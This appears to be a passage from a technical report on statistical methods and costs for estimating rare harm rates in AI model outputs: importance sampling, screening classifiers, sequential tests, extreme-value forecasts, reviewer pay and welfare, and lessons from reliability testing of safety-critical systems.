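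Every harm that reviewers find then comes from the top slice. Since the conditional test needs at least five harms, all on one side, the check succeeds whenever they find five or more. The number of harms in n outputs is close to a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n/1,000, so the power is

$$P(X\ge 5) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This reaches 80% at λ = 6.72, or 6,720 judgments per slice, for a total of about 13,400 instead of 74,000. Most of the saving comes from the larger difference, since the slices differ by 10 in 10,000 and the settings by only 5 in 10,000.

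Comparing slices instead of settings saves judgments even outside the worst case. If the slices had harm rates of 8 and 2 in 10,000, comparing them would take about 17,200 judgments per slice, while comparing the settings, at 8 and 5 in 10,000, would take about 89,200 per setting. Whenever the top slice is the more harmful one, the slice comparison takes between a sixth and a quarter of the judgments. It also takes fewer when reviewers make mistakes. With 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a second reviewer confirming each flag, it takes about 12,700 outputs per slice, or slightly more with an exact test, compared with 70,000 per setting.

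To run the comparison, the developer could draw 100 base-policy outputs for each prompt, rank them by proxy score, and give reviewers one at random from the top ten and one from the next ten. Scoring is automated, so only those two outputs need human review. Averaging the two slices' harm rates gives the rate at quantile 0.2. Adding a slice from the 20% mark to the 50% mark would also give the rate at quantile 0.5, without anyone rereading the earlier outputs.

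### Reweighting judged outputs across KL settings

Systems trained with a KL penalty have no nested slices, but their policies overlap, so one set of judgments can still serve several settings. The best policy for a penalty weight β makes each base-policy output more likely in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score. If reviewers have judged n base-policy outputs, the estimated harm rate at β is

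$$\hat p_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta}}$$

where x is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The average in the denominator needs only proxy scores, so the developer can calculate it from millions of outputs that nobody has read. Changing β changes the weights but not the verdicts.

The method fails when a few outputs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight. If the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution and the new policy is K nats away, this works out at n·e^(−2K). For 10,000 judged outputs:

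| KL from the base policy (nats) | Effective sample size | Outputs carrying half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,190 | about 3,270 |
| 1 | 1,350 | about 790 |
| 2.3 | 100 | about 160 |
| 5 | less than 1 | about 8 |

At 5 nats, the estimate depends largely on whether any of eight outputs is harmful. Judgments carry over much better between neighboring settings. For example, reweighting outputs from a policy at 1 nat to estimate the harm rate at 0.5 nats keeps about 84% of the sample.

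Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use this overlap in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They sample from a series of distributions, each biased slightly more toward unusual outputs, and pool all the samples with weights that account for every distribution in the series. These distributions have the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so a developer could build such a series from several values of β. Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, measuring how hard the text was to read, so its value for rare harms is untested. They generated each sample by editing the previous one, so successive outputs resemble each other and the analysis needs a design effect.

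A trained model only approximates the best policy for its β, so if the developer can get both models' probabilities for each output, it should use their actual ratio as the weight. But 10,000 outputs from the base policy contain only one harm on average, and even perfect weights can't add more. Reweighting only lets the developer use that same harm in the estimates for several settings.

### Importance sampling

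Importance sampling gives reviewers more harms to find. The developer draws outputs from another source in which harm is commoner, then gives each output less weight to undo the change. If g is the source and π is the policy under test, the harm rate is

$$p = \mathrm{E}_{y\sim g}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}\,x(y)\right]$$

where the average runs over outputs y from the source. Suppose the source does harm in 10% of its outputs and makes each harmful output exactly 100 times as likely as it is at quantile 0.1. Every harm then counts as one hundredth of a harm. To estimate quantile 0.1's harm rate with a standard error of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 900 outputs from the source, compared with 99,900 from quantile 0.1 itself.

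The estimate can be too low if the source rarely produces some kinds of harm. Suppose half of the harms at quantile 0.1 are dangerous medical advice, which the source gives only once in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 900 would contain no such advice 99% of the time. The estimate would then be near 5 in 10,000, half the true rate, and its standard error would be misleadingly small. The developer can limit this problem by drawing half the outputs from the setting under test. No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate needs at most about twice as many judgments as ordinary sampling.

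False alarms are just as serious. In the first example, a harmless output has a weight of about 1.1, so one false alarm counts as much as 111 real harms. At 99% specificity, the method no longer reduces the number of judgments needed. Having a second reviewer confirm each flag restores part of the reduction, to a factor of about six instead of more than 100.

Rico Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. First they showed how much a single response can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and compared each model's single most likely response with 10,000 sampled ones:

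| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge gave all these verdicts, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag in 10,000 responses, even if the model never produced a harmful one.

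For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used a version of each model modified to be more willing to produce harmful answers, but close enough to the original to keep the importance weights moderate. This method matched the estimates from ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms because the reference estimates came from 10,000 samples, which contain one harmful answer on average when the probability is 1 in 10,000.

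The saving is in samples per request, and the same automated judge scored both methods, so it doesn't measure how many human judgments the method would save. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings. An exact figure for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. When the researchers had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of harm often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A spot check of ordinary traffic therefore still needs many different prompts.

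*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a separate source. It starts many responses from the original model and pauses them at intervals. It then gives extra continuations to partial responses that look likely to turn harmful, and fewer to common, harmless-looking ones. Each response carries a weight that keeps the total probability unchanged, so poor guesses about which responses will turn harmful make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Liu and colleagues point out that the same samples remain valid if the definition of the rare event changes, which would suit a developer whose reviewers disagree about what counts as harm. The final responses are not independent, because several may share an opening.

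Rarer events are even harder to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using transformer models with one, two or four layers. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, and so returned an estimate of exactly zero. A competing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method did best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. A developer who gets a zero from importance sampling should suspect that the sampling missed the harm, rather than conclude that there is none.

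### Screening outputs before people read them

A developer can also have an automated classifier screen a large number of outputs, then send reviewers a sample of those it flags and a sample of those it passes. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose 0.1% of outputs at quantile 0.1 are harmful, and the classifier flags 1% of all outputs and catches 90% of the harmful ones. In 10,000 outputs, it would flag 100, of which 9 would be harmful, a rate of 9%.

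Reviewers need to judge only about 820 outputs from the flagged group to estimate its contribution to the overall harm rate with a standard error of 1 in 10,000. False alarms also matter much less in this group. With the usual error rates, reviewers would flag about 7.2 harmful and 0.9 harmless outputs for every 100 they read, so most of their flags would be correct.

The other 9,900 outputs still contain one harm, which judging the flagged outputs cannot reveal. Showing that the harm rate among unflagged outputs is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 judgments with no harm found, as many as it would take without a screen. Here the check would probably fail, because the true rate among unflagged outputs is almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

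To estimate the overall harm rate, the developer should divide the judgments between the groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For a standard error of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 3,700 flagged outputs and 12,700 unflagged ones, even though they will find almost no harm in the unflagged group. That total of 16,400 is about a sixth of the 99,900 needed without a screen.

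Comparing two settings can take far fewer human judgments, but only if the screen catches the same share of harms at both, which is a strong assumption. If that share is 90%, the developer can screen about 41,200 outputs per setting and have people read only the 410 or so that the screen flags. Comparing slices of the top fifth would reduce this to about 75 flagged outputs per slice. But a screen, like a human reviewer, may catch a smaller share of the harms at quantile 0.1 and so hide a difference between the settings. The developer therefore needs some evidence about what the screen misses at each setting, from seeded harms or from reading unflagged outputs.

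The gain also depends on how well the screen concentrates the harms. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* describes a screen for prompts instead of outputs. A model gave five responses to each of 5,694 prompts, and a classifier trained on the results ranked the prompts that had shown no failure. The researchers then sampled 150 responses per prompt. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

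That is useful for finding failures but not for measuring a harm rate. If a screen put 25.4% of harms in a tenth of the outputs, stratifying by it would save only about 4% of the judgments. Increasing the responses per prompt from five to 150 also hardly changed Qwen's overall failure rate, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%, although twice as many prompts had failed at least once.

### Prediction-powered inference

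The tuned version of prediction-powered inference can combine human judgments of a random sample with a screen's verdicts, which receive a weight λ:

$$\hat p = \bar x_{\text{judged}} + \lambda\left(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{judged}}\right)$$

Here x̄ is the share of judged outputs that people found harmful, and s̄ is the share that the screen flagged. If the judged sample contains more flagged outputs than usual, the formula lowers the estimated harm rate. The human verdicts keep the estimate unbiased even if the screen is poor, as long as the developer fixes λ without looking at those verdicts.

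Under the variance formula in Chen and colleagues, the fraction of judgments that prediction-powered inference saves for a rare harm, with unlimited screening and the best λ, is roughly the screen's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct. The screen in the example has a sensitivity of 90%, but only 9% of its flags are correct, so the saving is about 8%. It would be about 81% if nine in ten flags were correct, but few screens are that precise for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. For a standard error of 1 in 10,000, random review would take about 91,900 human judgments, while stratified review with the same screen takes 16,400.

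*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the automated judge's error rates together. Its method keeps the error rates within ranges based on the human labels, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that first grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

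The ranges would be very wide for rare harms. If people label 1,000 outputs at quantile 0.1 and find one harm, which the judge also flags, the method as Shen and colleagues describe it would allow the judge's sensitivity to be anywhere from about 35% to 94%. The human labels then provide too little information about the judge for the constraint to help much.

### Blind spots in automated judges

Automated screens can miss whole classes of problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company, Lumivate, runs to take food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. A built-in check decides whether each test conversation passes. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none.

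The cause was mostly poor design. The check failed a conversation only if the agent gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores from a language model that was also judging the transcripts. In 220 conversations, that model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, none of which caused a conversation to fail. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or tracking the cart. The model had no category for such problems, so it recorded 113 of them as "brand voice" faults.

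Other defects were harder to detect from one reply. An agent that adds the wrong item to a cart may describe the order politely and consistently several turns later, so a judge scoring only the last reply would miss the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest judging the whole conversation along with the changes to the cart. They tested a single agent on generated conversations weighted toward complicated orders, so their percentages don't apply to other systems.

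A spot check matters most when a screen flags nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the harm rate from zero flags, so people have to read outputs that the screen passed. Before relying on a screen, a developer should also confirm that it has a category for every kind of harm in the written definition, and that a verdict of "harmful" sends the output to a reviewer.

### Stopping a review early

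Reviewers often judge outputs in batches. If the developer tests the counts after each batch and stops once the result is significant, the false alarm rate rises above the stated rate, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. If two settings are equally harmful and the developer runs a 5% test at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 13%. With no limit on the number of tests, a significant result is almost certain eventually.

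Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows for repeated looks. To compare two settings, reviewers read equal numbers of outputs from each, in random order, and the developer updates a running likelihood ratio after every harm. The ratio compares a doubling of the harm rate with no difference. If the harm came from the looser setting, the developer multiplies the ratio by 4/3, because such a harm has a probability of two-thirds under a doubling and one-half otherwise. A harm from the tighter setting multiplies it by 2/3. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the stopping points are

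$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 0.21$$

Above 16 the developer concludes that the looser setting does twice the harm, and below 0.21 that the settings are equal.

By Wald's approximation, the review stops after an average of 34 harms if the rate has doubled and 23 if the settings are equal, compared with 56 in a fixed plan. In the running example, 34 harms correspond to about 22,500 outputs per setting, roughly 40% fewer than the fixed plan needs. The true averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually overshoots a stopping point. A particular review can also run longer than the fixed plan, so the developer should set a maximum in advance and allow for the resulting loss of power.

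Sequential review also works for bounding a single setting. Suppose the limit is 1 harm in 1,000 outputs. The developer tracks a likelihood ratio that compares a harm rate of half the limit with a rate exactly at the limit. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks. This leads to a simple rule: approve the setting as soon as the number of outputs read reaches

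$$5{,}990 + 1{,}390 \times (\text{harms found})$$

The sequential rule would eventually approve both a setting as safe as the base policy, after about 7,000 outputs on average, and the quantile 0.2 setting, after about 19,500. The fixed plan that allows 12 harms always takes about 19,440 outputs, and it rejects the quantile 0.2 setting 18% of the time. For a setting at the limit, however, review under the sequential rule would usually never end, so this rule also needs a maximum number of outputs.

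Repeating the calculation for every possible limit gives an always-valid interval, a range for the harm rate that keeps its stated coverage whenever the review stops. The developer usually averages the likelihood ratio over several alternative rates, which makes the interval a little wider at any moment than a fixed-sample one. With any method, second reviewers have to finish confirming a batch's flags before its harms enter the calculation, because early false alarms could otherwise stop the review.

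### Forecasting rare behavior

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harms too rare to appear in an evaluation. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's response would show a given behavior. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

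The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Let Q(n) be the probability exceeded by only 1 query in n. Jones and colleagues assume that, far enough into the tail, −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises linearly with ln n, and they fit the line to the ten highest-risk queries in the evaluation. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1 query in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. The factor is 6.91/9.21, or 0.75, so the line predicts a probability of about 1 in 180 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

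The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Over all the evaluation and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one bell curve to all the scores.

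The forecasts assume that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, which fails if attackers adapt or users change their habits. They also assume that the sample is large enough to reach the straight part of the tail. Because the line is fitted to ten queries, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. In most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which a computer can calculate directly, but real harm can take many wordings. A smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and searched them for keywords also gave accurate forecasts.

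Angell and colleagues reported good predictions with a related method, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests for evaluation and 70% for testing. That is a much easier test, since the testing set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its tail risk become accurate.

A developer can use extreme-value forecasts to predict whether some query will eventually produce a harm that never appeared in the spot check. The forecasts are too coarse for choosing between quantiles 0.2 and 0.1, because a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can't reveal a twofold difference. They also require an accurate probability for each query. A person who reads ten responses to a query can't tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero, so people can't measure these probabilities at a reasonable cost.

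## What human review costs and how much to buy

Comparing quantiles 0.1 and 0.2 by random sampling takes about 74,200 human judgments. If each one takes three minutes and reviewers earn $40 an hour, that is 3,710 hours of reading and about $148,000 in pay. If three people judge every output, the cost is about $445,000. Whether a review is worth the money depends on how long the chosen setting will stay in use, how many outputs it will produce, and how much harm a wrong choice would do.

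### The cost of a review

If N outputs each get R readings, the total pay is

$$\text{cost} = w\,\big[\,t\,(NR + F + S) + T\,\big]$$

where w is hourly pay, t is the time per reading in hours, F is the number of second reviews of flagged outputs, S is the number of readings of seeded harms, and T is the hours spent training reviewers and preparing the seeds.

The $148,000 estimate holds only if reviewers never make mistakes. If they catch 80% of harms and clear 99% of harmless outputs, and a second person reviews every flag, the comparison takes about 140,000 outputs and 1,500 second reviews. If 20 reviewers also need ten hours of training each, and 150 seeded harms each take half an hour to write and check, the total is about 7,360 hours and $294,000. Training, seeds and second reviews account for only $14,000 of this. Without the second reviews, the comparison would need 1.66 million judgments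 and cost $3.3 million.

Putting an upper bound on one setting's harm rate is far cheaper. If reviewers make no mistakes and find no harm in 2,995 outputs, that is enough to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. The review costs about $6,000.

Agents cost more to review because someone has to read the record of a whole task. At 30 minutes per record, 74,200 judgments take 37,100 hours and cost $1.48 million, or $4.45 million with three reviewers per record. But a long task gives an agent more chances to do harm, so the harm rate per task may be higher. If the rates at the two settings were 50 and 100 in 10,000, about 7,360 records would be enough, and reviewing them would cost $147,000, about the same as for short outputs.

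### Pay and time in recent projects

Published figures for human labeling vary widely, mainly because the tasks differ. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgments of whether a model's answer matched a reference answer. Each worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card, or about six seconds and two cents per judgment. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $416 for 5,000 hate speech labels on TikTok comments. At the pay rate of £9 an hour, that is roughly 25 seconds per comment.

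In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a cost of $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but used only some of their answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Locally recruited students cost more per 100 examples ($68.75) but less per usable example. Judging 100 examples took one to two hours, or about 36 to 72 seconds per example.

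Experts can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. This table applies these figures to the 74,200 judgments:

| Basis | Cost per judgment | Cost of 74,200 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Students checking answers against a reference | $0.02 | about $1,500 |
| Crowdworkers labeling short comments | $0.083 | about $6,200 |
| Crowdworkers judging pronouns, after discards | $0.93 | about $69,000 |
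| Assumed reviewer, 3 minutes at $40 an hour | $2 | $148,400 |
| Assumed reviewer, 30 minutes at $40 an hour | $20 | $1,484,000 |
| Oncologist, 3 minutes at $500 an hour | $25 | about $1,900,000 |

The cheapest rows are a poor guide to the cost of a spot check for harm. Checking a full response against a written definition takes longer than labeling a comment, and a reviewer who spends only six seconds per response will probably miss subtle harms. A developer can replace the assumed three minutes with a measured figure by timing reviewers on about a hundred outputs.

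Some research budgets also understate what the same work would cost a company. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) had six annotators with backgrounds in mental health, but four, including two licensed counselors, worked without pay. The stated rate was 20 RMB an hour, or about $3. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) used native speakers whom the researchers' institution already employed at ₹37,200 a month, which is less than $3 an hour for a 160-hour month.

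Whole projects have spent less than the running comparison would cost. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to prepare and clean test data. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) spent about $14,000 on 23 annotators in South Korea, at an average of $8.83 an hour, to convert exam papers into structured text. At $2 per judgment, these budgets would buy about 24,000 and 7,000 judgments. Either would pay for enough judgments to establish an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, but neither would pay for the comparison by random sampling. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, used a smaller human check, in which 18 annotators judged 3,000 outputs.

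### Delay and distressing material

Twenty people each reading six hours a day would finish the 7,360-hour review in about 61 working days, or three months. The agent review, at 37,100 hours, would take them more than a year. Longer shifts would save little time if tired reviewers made more mistakes, which is why *LLMEval-Fair* spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days. If the developer updates the model during the review, the results may describe a system that is no longer in use.

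Breaks also cost money. If reviewers read for six of every eight paid hours, each hour of reading costs $53 instead of $40, and the cost of the comparison rises from $148,000 to $198,000.

Some harmful outputs describe violence, abuse or suicide, and reading them can distress reviewers. In a random sample from the two settings, a person who reads 20 outputs an hour will see a harmful one about once every 67 hours. Designs that reduce the number of judgments needed do so by showing reviewers a higher share of harmful outputs. If an automated screen sends reviewers outputs of which 9% are harmful, the same person will see nearly two an hour. Second reviewers also see a higher share, because they read only what someone else has flagged. Harmless outputs can be upsetting too, such as a good answer to a user who describes being abused.

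A developer should tell reviewers what they may read before they agree to the work, let them decline particular subjects, limit their daily hours on flagged material, and pay for counseling. With a limit of two hours a day, one reviewer needs about 20 working days to review 820 flagged outputs. Letting reviewers opt out may also change the results, because those who find a subject most disturbing may be the most likely to call an output harmful. If some withdraw, the developer should reassign the remaining reviewers so that both settings keep the same mix of reviewers.

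### When more judgments are worth buying

A review has value only if its result could change the decision. In the earlier pricing example, quantile 0.1 earned $0.001 more per output than quantile 0.2, each harm cost $5, and the system produced a million outputs a day. Suppose the developer considers two possibilities equally likely. In the first, quantile 0.1 causes 5 more harms per 10,000 outputs than quantile 0.2, so switching to it loses $1,500 a day. In the second, the settings are equally harmful, so switching gains $1,000 a day.

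Without a review, switching would lose $250 a day on average, so the developer should stay at quantile 0.2. Now suppose the developer runs the usual test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, and switches unless the test finds more harm at quantile 0.1. The average gain per day is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 \times \$1{,}000 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.20 \times \$1{,}500 = \$325$$

At that rate, the $148,400 review pays for itself only if the chosen setting stays in use for about 460 days. Other sample sizes give these results, using the normal approximation:

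| Judgments in total | Cost | Power | Average gain per day | Days of use needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 36% | −$4 | never |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | 57% | $154 | about 520 |
| 74,200 | $148,400 | 80% | $325 | about 460 |
| 120,000 | $240,000 | 94% | $427 | about 560 |
| 200,000 | $400,000 | 99% | $470 | about 850 |

The smallest review is worse than no review if the developer treats a non-significant result as permission to switch. The largest review, at 200,000 judgments, costs $160,000 more than one with 120,000 and adds only $43 a day.

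A review becomes more valuable as traffic grows, while its cost stays the same. At ten million outputs a day, the 74,200 judgments would pay for themselves in about 46 days. Better sampling also shortens the payback period. Comparing slices of the top fifth, with realistic reviewers and second reviews, costs about $51,000 for the same statistical power and would pay for itself in about 160 days at the original traffic.

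In a real decision, the difference in harm between the settings could take more than two values, and a developer can extend the calculation by averaging over all of them. The calculation should also include the cost of waiting for the result, which is $1,000 a day if the settings are equally harmful.

### Kaur's evidence threshold

Kaur turns the same reasoning into a rule for how strong the evidence must be. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when

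$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{data}) \times L \;\le\; P(\text{safe} \mid \text{data})$$

which means that the odds of "unsafe" after the review must be at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds O times Λ, the likelihood ratio of "unsafe" to "safe". The developer should therefore deploy only if

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O}$$

In the pricing example, a wrong switch costs $1,500 a day and a missed opportunity costs $1,000, so L is 1.5. At even odds, the threshold is 0.67. A non-significant result from the 74,200 judgments has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which is low enough to justify switching. With 20,000 judgments, the ratio is just above the threshold, so the same result would not justify it. If each harm cost $50 instead of $5, L would be 24 and the threshold 0.04. Even the larger review could not justify switching then, so the developer shouldn't buy it.

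In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the system is safe, which gives a threshold of 0.01. An unsafe system does harm at some rate p, and a safe one does harm at half that rate. If reviewers find no harms, reaching the threshold takes 9,204 outputs when p is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when p is 1 in 10,000. At $2 per judgment, those reviews cost about $18,000 and $184,000.

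A system at the "safe" rate would have only about a 1% chance of passing either test, because it would rarely produce that many outputs in a row without a harmful one. The developer can keep the same threshold and tolerate some harmful outputs by adding about 1,390 outputs to the 9,204 for each harmful one found. A setting that produces 5 harmful outputs in 10,000 would then need about 30,000 outputs on average to pass, at a cost of $60,000. If the realistic alternative to a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is a much lower rate, such as 1 in 100,000, about 4,650 outputs with no harmful ones meet the threshold, and a system at the lower rate would achieve this 95% of the time.

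The loss ratio is a matter of judgment, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement at 1 in 1,000 from 9,204 clean outputs to about 13,800.

Delay can also do harm beyond the money lost. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which self-driving cars go on sale when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver, then keep improving. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. The figure depends on assumptions about how fast the cars improve and spread, but it shows why a developer shouldn't treat delay as harmless.

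### Harms too rare for any affordable sample

Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million outputs takes about 3 million judgments with no harm found. At three minutes each, those judgments take 150,000 hours and cost $6 million. A system that produces a million outputs a day could still cause this harm about once a day.

Engineers met the same difficulty with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Speeding up the software has limited benefit, because someone still has to check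 whether each answer is right. Checking is the main constraint for AI outputs, since a system can generate millions of responses far faster than people can read them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system will run for a further time t without failure, after running for time t₀ without one, is

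$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives an even chance of another thousand. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants an even chance that the system will run for a million without failure, must be nearly convinced of the system's reliability before the test begins.

Repairing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

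Test driving requires similarly large samples. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than American drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer would take the fleet more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Even that estimate is too low, because the calculation treats the human fatality rate as known exactly.

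### How prior evidence can reduce testing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In reply, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a way to include this knowledge without having to specify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate already meets an ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the least favorable one. After a record with no failures, the least favorable prior puts the remaining probability just above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. Reaching confidence c that the rate is below p then takes about

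$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

trials without failure. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that their cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers. The 275 million miles fall to 69 million. If they are only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The same formula applies to a spot check. Under the ordinary test, a developer needs 2,995 clean outputs to be 95% sure that a setting's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who is already 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 830, but one who is only 50% sure needs about 3,270. Prior evidence therefore saves judgments only if it is fairly strong. No amount of testing lets the method support a limit tighter than the goal ε, here 1 in 10,000.

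Strong prior confidence needs evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests using simulations, verification of simple backup systems, and the record of how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such records could justify much confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

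When the conservatism setting is a quantile, earlier reviews give firmer evidence about a new setting than they do in most systems. The harm rate at quantile 0.1 is at most twice the rate at quantile 0.2, so if reviewers have found no harm in 5,990 outputs at 0.2, they can conclude that the rate at 0.1 is below 1 in 1,000 without reading any outputs at that setting. This holds only if both settings use the same base policy, proxy score and kinds of prompt.

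### Choosing without a decisive spot check

If the developer can't afford a sample large enough to settle the question, it can keep the tighter setting, but this gives up the benefits of the looser one and doesn't show that the tighter one is safe. A policy at quantile 0.2 may still cause five times as much harm as the base policy, whose rate for a very rare harm is usually unknown. But the quantile guarantee holds however rare the harm is, whereas a KL limit offers little protection against a harm that occurs once in a million outputs.

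Another option is to judge a more common event that tends to precede the harm. Kalra and Paddock's comparison needs 11 billion miles of driving for deaths but only 65 million for reported crashes. For an AI system, a reviewer might count answers that begin to help with a dangerous request, whether or not they give usable instructions. If these precursors occur in 5 and 10 of 10,000 outputs at the two settings, comparing them takes 74,200 judgments. If one precursor in 1,000 leads to the harm, comparing the harms directly would take about 74 million.

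The precursor count is misleading if the share of precursors that lead to harm differs between settings. Suppose quantile 0.1 halves the number of precursors but triples the share that lead to harm. That setting would look twice as safe but do 50% more harm. Checking the share also takes a lot of review, since showing that fewer than 1 precursor in 1,000 leads to harm requires 2,995 precursors with no harm. Reviewers would have to read about 3 million outputs to find that many, unless the developer can produce precursors on purpose. The count would also miss harms that arise without the precursor.

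Companies testing self-driving cars record disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, and these became less frequent as testing went on. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the falling rate as a measure of safety. A company may work to reduce the count instead of the risk, and a driver who trusts the car may fail to take over when necessary.

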